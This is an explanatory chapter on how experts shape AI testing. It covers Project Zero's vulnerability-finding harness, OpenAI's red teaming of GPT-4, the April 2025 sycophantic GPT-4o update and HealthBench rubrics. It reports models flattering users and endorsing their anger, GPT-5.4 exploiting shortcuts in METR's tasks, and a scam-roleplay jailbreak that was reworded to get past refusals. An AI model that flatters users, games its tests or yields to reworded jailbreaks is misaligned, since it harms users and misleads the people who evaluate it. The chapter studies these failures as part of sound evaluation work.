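Security practitioners also know how people find flaws in software, which matters when evaluators test whether an AI model can do the same. Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), released in April 2024, tests for this and other security risks. To test whether models could find flaws, the researchers generated small programs at random, so that no model could have seen them in training, and put a known flaw in each. The model had to supply an input that made the program misbehave. A score of 1 meant complete success, and some tests gave half a point for partial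 success.

The models did poorly, and most scored zero on the tests of buffer overflows, where a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites neighbouring memory. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models "aren't likely to disrupt" attack and defence in this area, but expected scores to rise as models became better at programming.

Two months later, members of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, published much higher scores for one of the same models. Glazunov and Brand (2024) wrote that many published methods for testing models on such work "went counter to our intuition and experience". In Meta's test, the model received an entire program and had to give only the final answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, and Glazunov and Brand considered these conditions unrealistically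 difficult.

Meta's team had security expertise. One of its thirteen authors, Cornelius Aschermann, was known for his work on fuzzing, which looks for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs. Another, Joshua Saxe, had co-written a textbook on detecting malware, and the paper's acknowledgements include Meta's offensive security and product security groups. Glazunov and Brand praised the test for having a clear outcome, since a program either crashes or does not. The teams differed over how the model should be allowed to work. Bhatt and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on the software around a model, which makes comparisons easier, while Project Zero wanted to know what a model could do with a practitioner's tools.

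### Five habits turned into software

Project Zero responded by building a program, which the team named Naptime because they hoped to nap while it did their job. They based its design on five principles that describe how they work.

People who look for security flaws think a problem through before they try anything, so Naptime lets the model reason at length. They then try an input, watch what the program does and adjust, so the model can also run the program and see the result. The model can run short scripts because people do not do long calculations in their heads. It also has a debugger that shows the state of the program at any moment and a browser for finding related code.

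A researcher who reports a flaw has to demonstrate it, so Naptime accepts a solution only when an automatic check confirms it. Researchers also consider several possible explanations and abandon those that lead nowhere. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would do this within a single attempt, but it did so very inefficiently, so they let it start afresh up to 20 times, with up to 16 steps in each attempt.

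Much of this was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Any flaw hunter could have told an evaluator that flaw hunters always run the program they are examining, but might not have thought it worth mentioning. Once this know-how was built into a tool, other evaluators could in principle use the tool without ever having hunted for a flaw.

A smaller omission had a similar effect. Meta's instructions didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 on the buffer overflow tests. Any security specialist would have found the goal obvious, but the model's instructions apparently had to state it.

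### Tools and repeated tries

Glazunov and Brand announced that the top score had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a second set covering more varied ways of corrupting a program's memory. These figures combine the effects of better working conditions and more attempts. The detailed results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo make it possible to separate the two effects.

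| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, after removing an easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Naptime gave the model tools, room to reason and the chance to correct itself, and these conditions accounted for most of the gain on the buffer overflow tests. Twenty tries without them raised the score only to 0.20, and all of those successes were partial ones, which a model could get by chance with an input of about the right length. The comparison does not separate the tools' contribution from that of the other conditions.

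On memory corruption, by contrast, Naptime hardly helped on a single try, and 20 tries without it helped only a little, but 20 tries with it more than doubled the score. Part of the announced improvement also came from a change in measurement. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 under Meta's original conditions to 0.32 when Project Zero only added a tool that detects crashes more reliably. The announced starting point of 0.24 does not match any model in the detailed results.

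When Glazunov and Brand read through the successful attempts, they noticed that some of the programs contained an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger than the intended one. The scores alone would not have revealed this. After they removed the flaw, the best score for any model fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

Scoring a model on the best of its 20 attempts makes more sense in hacking tests than in the biological tests, where a beginner may not recognise the right answer. Someone looking for a software flaw can run all 20 inputs and see which one crashes the program. Bhatt and colleagues averaged repeated attempts, which measures how reliable a model is but underestimates what an attacker can do when only one attempt in 20 has to work.

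### What the test still left out

Glazunov and Brand did not think a perfect score on Meta's tests made a model a security researcher. Every test contains a flaw, and the input always reaches it by the same simple route. In their own work, much of the difficulty is deciding where to look in a very large program and working out which parts an attacker could influence. They compared the tests to one limited step in a human review, and said models needed to improve substantially before they would make a real difference to a researcher's daily work.

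That progress came quickly. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, Naptime's successor, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Finding them meant searching large, real programs, a task the 2024 tests had left out. Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong cybersecurity safeguards, while security organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model.

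The practitioners' advice about testing has therefore lasted longer than their assessment of the models. They knew from experience what a flaw hunter needs, but had no comparable basis for judging how fast AI would improve. Their method also gave an earlier warning than Meta's, whose 0.05 result gave people in spring 2024 much less reason to expect what happened over the next two years.

### Reporting flaws to the people who can fix them

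Security researchers also have a custom for sharing what they find. Someone who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time to fix it, and then publishes the details so that users can protect themselves and other researchers can learn from the case. Project Zero normally allows 90 days. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws and set out what they may test without risking legal action.

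The custom took shape over decades of disputes between researchers and companies, and AI developers have only partly adopted it. Apruzzese and colleagues recommended bug bounties for machine learning systems, partly because academics found it daunting to approach the companies that run them. Longpre and colleagues, specialists in software security, AI, law and policy, went further in their proposal *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued that developers' own staff and contractors cannot find every problem in systems that so many people use in so many ways.

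Their plan has three parts. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, not only conventional security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

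Such a scheme would bring in people no company has thought to invite, whereas OpenAI selects the outside testers it consults before a release. A pharmacist who notices that a chatbot repeatedly confuses two drugs could report it without being a security expert or knowing anyone at the developer. As with incident reporting in aviation, people would have to trust that their reports would not be used against them.

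However, AI failures are harder to report than ordinary software flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that conventional flaws are usually reproducible, easy to explain and fairly clear in severity. A language model may answer the same question harmfully once and harmlessly the next time, and people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. If a failure occurs in 6 per cent of attempts, a developer who tries the same question ten times has a 54 per cent chance of never seeing it. A useful report therefore has to state how many times the person tried and how often the model failed, which a typical user would not think to record.

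Fixing a model is also less certain than fixing ordinary software. A software company can often correct the faulty code and check that the flaw is gone. But when a developer retrains a model to refuse one harmful request, the model may still answer similar requests, or start refusing harmless ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend several rounds of attack and repair, which they expect to make attacks more expensive but not impossible.

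It may also be unclear who should make the repair. If a hospital's AI assistant gives dangerous advice, the cause could be the model, the instructions a software supplier added, or the records the hospital connected. The person reporting the problem usually cannot tell which, and a developer who receives the report may be unable to reproduce the failure without the hospital's data.

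## OpenAI's outside testers, from GPT-4 to the update withdrawn in April 2025

Anyone can report a problem through a disclosure scheme once a product is in use, but before a release the developer has to choose whom to ask. OpenAI has brought in outside experts since 2022, when it invited some to test its image generator DALL-E 2. Several of those who tested its language model GPT-4 later that year have described the work themselves.

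### The experts who tested GPT-4

Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that 50 people tested GPT-4, and interviewed more than a dozen of them. They were academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, mostly from the United States and Europe. Each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI looked for expertise in fields including chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. It first guessed where the risks were highest, revised that guess as results came in, and ran more rounds of testing as it added safeguards.

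Some testers' findings led to changes in GPT-4. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, asked it about cyberattacks on military systems and got more detailed instructions than she had expected. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such malicious requests, and Kahn and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer over the months of testing.

Other problems remained after the testing. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, wrote prompts in English and Farsi and found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. She still saw overt stereotypes about marginalised communities in later versions. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the only tester from Africa, said the model sometimes answered him like a prejudiced white person. Training a model to refuse a recognisable type of request is probably easier than removing a bias from its ordinary answers.

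The testers' main worry about weapons was that GPT-4 could shorten a non-expert's research by finding and explaining public but obscure information, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). OpenAI published few examples in this area, so outsiders cannot tell how the testers reached that conclusion.

### What tools added to the model

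Andrew White, a chemical engineer who designs new materials, had used early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023). He connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, which let it suggest a compound that might serve as a weapon and find a company to make it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety report released with the model, describes a similar exercise in which a tester gave the model tools to search the literature and a commercial catalogue.

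Chemists look things up and check what they can buy, so White tested the model under the conditions in which a chemist would use it. A tester who only asked questions would have learned what GPT-4 knew about chemistry but not what it could do under those conditions. Google's vulnerability researchers later did much the same as White when they gave a model a debugger.

Murgia reports that OpenAI used the findings to keep such results out of the public version. The company soon launched plug-ins, which let outside services connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had tested them first, but several testers were still uneasy because each new connection could give the model abilities that nobody had examined. Heather Frase, who had worked on operational tests of major defence systems, told Murgia that "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". She wanted a public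 record of incidents involving language models, like those for consumer fraud.

### Two months with little guidance

Nathan Labenz came to the red team as an OpenAI customer. He had co-founded Waymark, a video-editing company that used OpenAI's models, and got access to GPT-4 in August 2022. The model impressed him so much that he asked to join a safety review. He told the story in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay he published after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023.

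Labenz remembers about 30 participants, fewer than Murgia's 50, perhaps because people joined at different times. He thought only half were engaged. OpenAI gave the testers little direction, coaching or feedback, and most had little skill in writing prompts. Many underestimated GPT-4 because their prompts stopped it from reasoning step by step.

This was a failure of capability elicitation, and more knowledge of chemistry or law would not have prevented it. Anthropic's biosecurity experts also had to learn how to talk to a model. Labenz, by contrast, had no specialist field, but he says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, or well over 600 hours. OpenAI could have paired him with specialists who had 10 hours to spare, much as RAND put someone who knew language models on its planning teams.

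The first version Labenz tested would help with anything. Late in the project, OpenAI gave him another version, which it expected to refuse every unsafe category of request. He found that it still failed to refuse a blunt question about mass killing. He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the company did not have the model under control and that its successor might be too dangerous to release. When he asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the launch, staff said they could not tell him.

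Labenz then approached a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. OpenAI heard that he was talking to people outside the company and removed him from the red team. The board member thanked him and said they would pursue the matter internally.

This account comes only from Labenz, who was party to the dispute, but it includes evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company first launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and with safeguards that worked far better than those he had tested. He later wrote that OpenAI had earned a lot of trust from him. Still, a prompt he had written during the project to make the model play a scammer worked on every version of GPT-4 for about a year. GPT-4 Turbo then refused it but complied with a subtler wording. Because OpenAI told testers nothing about its plans, Labenz could not know at the time which of his warnings the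 company was acting on.

### From a tester's finding to a repeatable test

Two years later OpenAI published a more orderly method in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do. For each area they try to state who might be harmed, by what and by whom. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 included misinformation and bias in pictures.

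OpenAI also has to decide which version the experts will see, and each choice hides something.

| Version given to testers | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early abilities and the underlying risk | Abilities that later training brings out; how the finished product behaves |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | How safe the finished product is |
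| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether filters and other defences hold | How the company detects and stops abusive users |
| After release | How the product works as users meet it | Nothing in the product itself, but users meet the problems first |

The interface also affects testing. Testers who use the ordinary ChatGPT screen behave more like customers. API access lets them send many prompts automatically. A dedicated platform can show several answers side by side, which makes it easier to notice that a model is only sometimes harmful.

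Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. OpenAI may also ask them to explain how they arrived at that rating. This explanation could record some of an expert's tacit knowledge, because it describes what made the expert worry. As with the surgeons' explanations, though, a short note probably captures only part of the reasoning.

OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they either write one or change how they want the model to behave. They can also turn the examples into an automated test. Outside testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A program based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes users' requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each forbidden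 request or rewritten it acceptably.

The method worked well for a fault in GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* records that more than 100 outsiders tested it. During red teaming, the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built a test that detects any voice it had not approved. Such a test is fairly simple to design because everyone agrees on the right behaviour. A test for Gollo's complaint would be much harder to write, since someone has to recognise the prejudice in an answer before a program can count it.

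Ahmad and colleagues list several limits of this testing. Findings go out of date when the model changes. The work is expensive, can distress people who have to read harmful material, and may reveal methods that attackers could use. Testers might also profit from their early access to the product. As models improve, fewer people know enough to tell whether an answer is dangerous.

Automation helps reduce the cost. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a model trained to attack other models. Earlier automated attackers tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that failed, so OpenAI rewarded this one for attacks that succeeded and differed from its previous attempts. Someone still has to decide what kinds of harm it should look for.

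### Surveys, reviews and a playbook

In 2025 OpenAI began to describe another way of using specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of experts a version of the model that refused nothing and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the experts filled in surveys about how much the model would help experts like them compared with novices, and noted where it gave real help with a step and where it only summarised.

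Specialists can judge from experience whether an answer would have helped them, but they have to guess how a novice would use it. The specialists who made forecasts for the Active Site trial, for example, greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed. The survey answers about novices therefore deserve less confidence than those about experts.

OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its methods when they could not easily repeat the work themselves. Few organisations can afford to retrain a large model to see how dangerous it might become, so reviewers spent several weeks examining how OpenAI had done this for its gpt-oss models. Their advice led to some of the virology and troubleshooting tests described earlier. OpenAI had only thanked Labenz, but this time it published a list of the recommendations it adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

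These outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish about unreleased models and can veto it. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. It offers to pay the assessors, and payment never depends on the result. Several groups have published reports under these terms.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) concentrates on how to interpret a test score. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. They should also describe the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. In one set of British government tests of hacking ability, a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved performance by up to 59 per cent.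 Performance was still rising at the limit, so a score from such a test is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then read what the model had done and found that it had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

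METR's reviewers could overrule the first score because they could point to particular cheats. An expert who only feels that something is wrong has a weaker case. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives or flatters people, as opposed to its abilities. A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made its model too flattering.

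### The update that felt slightly off

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

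OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday, traces the fault to training. A developer scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

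An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total and approval for the rest, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If quality counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

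The results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour had generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

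Finally, expert testers talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". These testers were employees with long experience of designing models who knew the company's written rules for how a model should behave. OpenAI used outside red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new products, but it mentions none in its account of this update.

Some staff testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable figures against a few colleagues' unease. It relied on the figures and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

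The A/B test figures were weaker evidence than they appeared. They measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' ratings. If people reward flattery, they will reward it in both training and the test, so the test was poorly suited to catch the fault. The staff testers were judging whether the model behaved as it should rather than whether people liked it.

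The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers (Willison, 2025). Two OpenAI employees quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* stressed different causes. A model designer blamed the instructions that accompanied the launch, and the head of model behaviour said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

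The testers' unease looks justified in hindsight, but OpenAI has not said how often they had felt similar unease about updates that turned out well. If every new version seems odd at first, the feeling is a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein would also ask how much practice the testers had had. The testers got good feedback, because they tried each version before launch and could soon see how it fared, but OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

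OpenAI could have delayed the update while someone sat down with the uneasy testers, went through particular conversations and asked what they would have expected the model to say. Interviewers use this method to uncover surgeons' unspoken decisions. In a few days, it might have turned the testers' "slightly off" into a claim that staff could test, such as "it agrees with everything".

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known faults. But volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as the first users did, so the value of their feedback will depend on what OpenAI asks them.

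The company also said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. Knowledge of this use came from deployment, and the release tests did not yet reflect it. OpenAI has since set up advisory groups that include physicians and specialists in well-being.

### Where findings get lost

Two interview studies of other organisations suggest that a tester's warning can be lost well before anyone weighs it against figures. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested AI systems, managed such work or studied it. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was complete, when a serious finding would threaten the launch. One tester recalled his boss hinting that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team got into the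 systems behind a weather-forecasting product through a weakness that the defenders could not repair. Its leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

Managers can also narrow a test so much that an expert's knowledge hardly matters. A crisis management specialist was invited to test a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Someone without his training could have done most of this work. The testers also tended to be junior, and one project had six testers and seventeen senior engineers.

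Even advice that a company welcomes may not fit its product. One company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, who recommended standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users became confused or impatient when a chatbot asked the questions, so the company had to shorten them. The psychologists knew how patients respond to a therapist but had no experience of how people respond to a machine.

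Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews show how findings can get lost, but not how often this happens or whether it happens at OpenAI.

Researchers can also lose knowledge when they turn it into a dataset. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of harmful prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, although one pointed out that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

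Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, usually along with their definitions of harm. According to one, most of the prompts in a popular collection were rewordings of the same few harmful acts. Nineteen studied only single questions and answers. That approach could easily miss some of the harms of April 2025, because a reply that sounds kind on its own may be harmful when it is the tenth in a row to feed someone's anger.

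Most of these people worked at universities, and only three of the sixteen industry practitioners whom the researchers invited agreed to take part. Their experience is therefore better evidence about the public datasets that companies may borrow than about companies' private tests. One participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its safety tests broke the terms of use. Outside testers whom OpenAI has not chosen face this risk, which Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to remove by promising such testers protection.

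### The charge of "security theater"

In the best-known criticism of red teaming, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six exercises, including OpenAI's work on GPT-4, and 104 research papers. They concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

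All six exercises found harmful behaviour, yet none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisers often gave testers a vague goal, and testers with little time went back to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Companies followed no common standard for reporting what they had tested, what it cost or what they had fixed. Feffer and colleagues also wrote that a company's own staff may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to make it happen.

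OpenAI concedes part of this critique. Ahmad and colleagues cite it when they write that red teaming is not a panacea, and they add that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers to account. OpenAI responds by combining red teaming with automated tests, so that every later model is checked for the problems an expert has found.

A defender could also say that a release proves little, because a developer that has repaired the flaws testers found has no reason to hold the model back. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming was useful in this sense, since in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they found that companies published too little for anyone to check the repairs. Because they relied on public documents, they could not rule out good work that companies had kept private.

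The testers' accounts of GPT-4 fill in some of what was missing, and they suggest that the testing was not entirely for show. Kahn saw the model's answers on cyberattacks improve while she was testing it. But Labenz's scam prompt kept working long after he had reported the problem, and nothing OpenAI published at the launch showed which case was typical.

The criticism about power has held up better. In April 2025, people inside the company reported their doubts about the update before the launch, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has since promised that such doubts can stop a release. Outsiders could judge whether it keeps that promise if it published its testers' objections to each release and its response to each objection, as it did with the reviewers' recommendations for gpt-oss.

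## Doctors' judgment turned into scoring rules

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users. OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about the update before its release, but they had no scores to set against the favourable test results. A rubric can turn an expert's judgement into a score. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a large test that uses physicians' rubrics to score models' medical answers.

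### From a conversation to a score

OpenAI made HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It consists of 5,000 conversations in which a patient or health worker consults a chatbot. Some of the conversations are synthetic and others came from people trying to make a model fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the chatbot's next reply, about ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and awareness of context.

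Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score for the conversation is:

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Suppose a user writes that her father is suddenly slurring his speech and cannot lift his left arm, and asks whether he should lie down for an hour. A physician might write the five criteria below, which are invented for this example. A response that recommends aspirin loses points because aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

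| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Opens with that advice | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Names a stroke as a likely cause | +3 | Met | Met |
| Asks when the symptoms began | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Met | Met |

The positive points add up to 20. Reply A earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points and scores 0.25. Without the aspirin it would score 0.65. Reply B earns 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 points and scores −0.15.

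A response loses points when it is marked "met" on a criterion with negative points, and a grader could easily get this wrong. The grader's instructions, reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), therefore include an example in which someone asks whether smoking is good for you. A correct answer does not meet the negative criterion, so it loses no points.

A model's overall score is the average of its scores across all conversations. The official procedure, as described in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), limits only this average to between 0 and 1, so a harmful reply in one conversation lowers the overall score. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. A model that scored −0.15 in one conversation and 0.65 in another would average 0.25 by the first method and 0.325 by the second.

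Under either method, a reply's good points can make up for dangerous advice. A reply that met all four positive criteria and still recommended aspirin would score 0.60, the same as the average for OpenAI's o3, the best model when HealthBench came out. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives the lowest mark for any critical failure, however good the rest of the conversation is. This is closer to how a hospital would treat a dangerous error, but a good conversation can get the lowest mark if the grader wrongly identifies a critical failure.

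### How often the physicians agreed

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark replies against 34 of the criteria. It reported that physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75 per cent of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians.

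By Borgohain and Mariathas's count, the physicians split on 22.5 per cent of cases, nearly all of which were marked by only two physicians. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, and two people who ticked "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65 per cent of the time.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks and the criterion for 15.8 per cent, while the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28 per cent of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13 per cent of those in which the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain. Doctors marking a transcript can't ask the patient for a missing fact as they would in a clinic, so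 they have to make assumptions, which may differ from one doctor to another.

However, missing information explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so better-written conversations would remove only some of the disagreement. No physician marked the same case twice, so part of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have marked the same case differently a week later.

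### Physicians' answers against models' answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the HealthBench questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working alone scored lowest. Physicians who could edit answers from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the physicians' answers.

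OpenAI cautions that doctors do not normally write chat replies to medical questions. Doctors also write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a checklist may favour a thorough model over a busy doctor who mentions only what matters most.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help with a consultation, writing and documentation, or medical research. To correct for length, it lowers each score by 0.0000294 for every character over 2,000 and raises it by the same amount for every character under 2,000, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). An answer of 4,400 characters therefore loses about 7 points out of 100, and a 94-word answer gains about 4.

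The physicians who supplied the human answers had unlimited time and could use the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these results:

| Source of the answers | Score (of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
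| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The best system beat the physicians by 15 points, though OpenAI both wrote the test and built the winning system. The choice of cases did make the test harder for the models, since about a third came from physicians deliberately looking for models' weaknesses and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations. The 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 alone and the same model in the clinicians' product suggests that the software around a model matters as much here as in Project Zero's hacking tests.

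General models have since caught up with the clinicians' product. *KMed-31B Technical Report* reports scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5. In *InclusionMed* (The InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), an independent group reran the test on newer models and broke down the results for ten. All ten scored highest on communicating with patients, with a median of 69.1. The median was 55.5 for clinical decisions and 48.8 for safety and ethics, where individual models ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Similarly, in Cho and colleagues' experiment with tutors, the model's guidance improved tone more than usefulness. The InclusionMed group dropped the original HealthBench from its ranking because the scores no longer separated models well.

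Psychiatry had the lowest median of the six named specialties, at 49.4, though GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2.

### Guides to good and bad replies

OpenAI had begun working with clinicians on mental health well before these results. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve ChatGPT's default model. They wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated models' replies, and advised on the overall approach.

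The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and what a model should and should not do in them. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside mental health experts reviewed the company's definitions and policies. Under the guides, for example, a model should not agree with a frightened user that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, but should acknowledge his fear and steer him towards help.

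OpenAI used the guides both to train and to evaluate the model. It estimated that, in actual use, the October 2025 version gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the guides. It also reported results from automated tests and from clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 replies.

| Subject | Replies that passed the automated test, August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
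|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% |

On psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73 to 8 per cent in the automated test, a drop of 89 per cent, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39 per cent. The two drops are measured against different older models, so the gap need not mean that the clinicians judged more strictly. But such a gap would be expected if the model had learned to satisfy the guides better than it had learned to satisfy clinicians.

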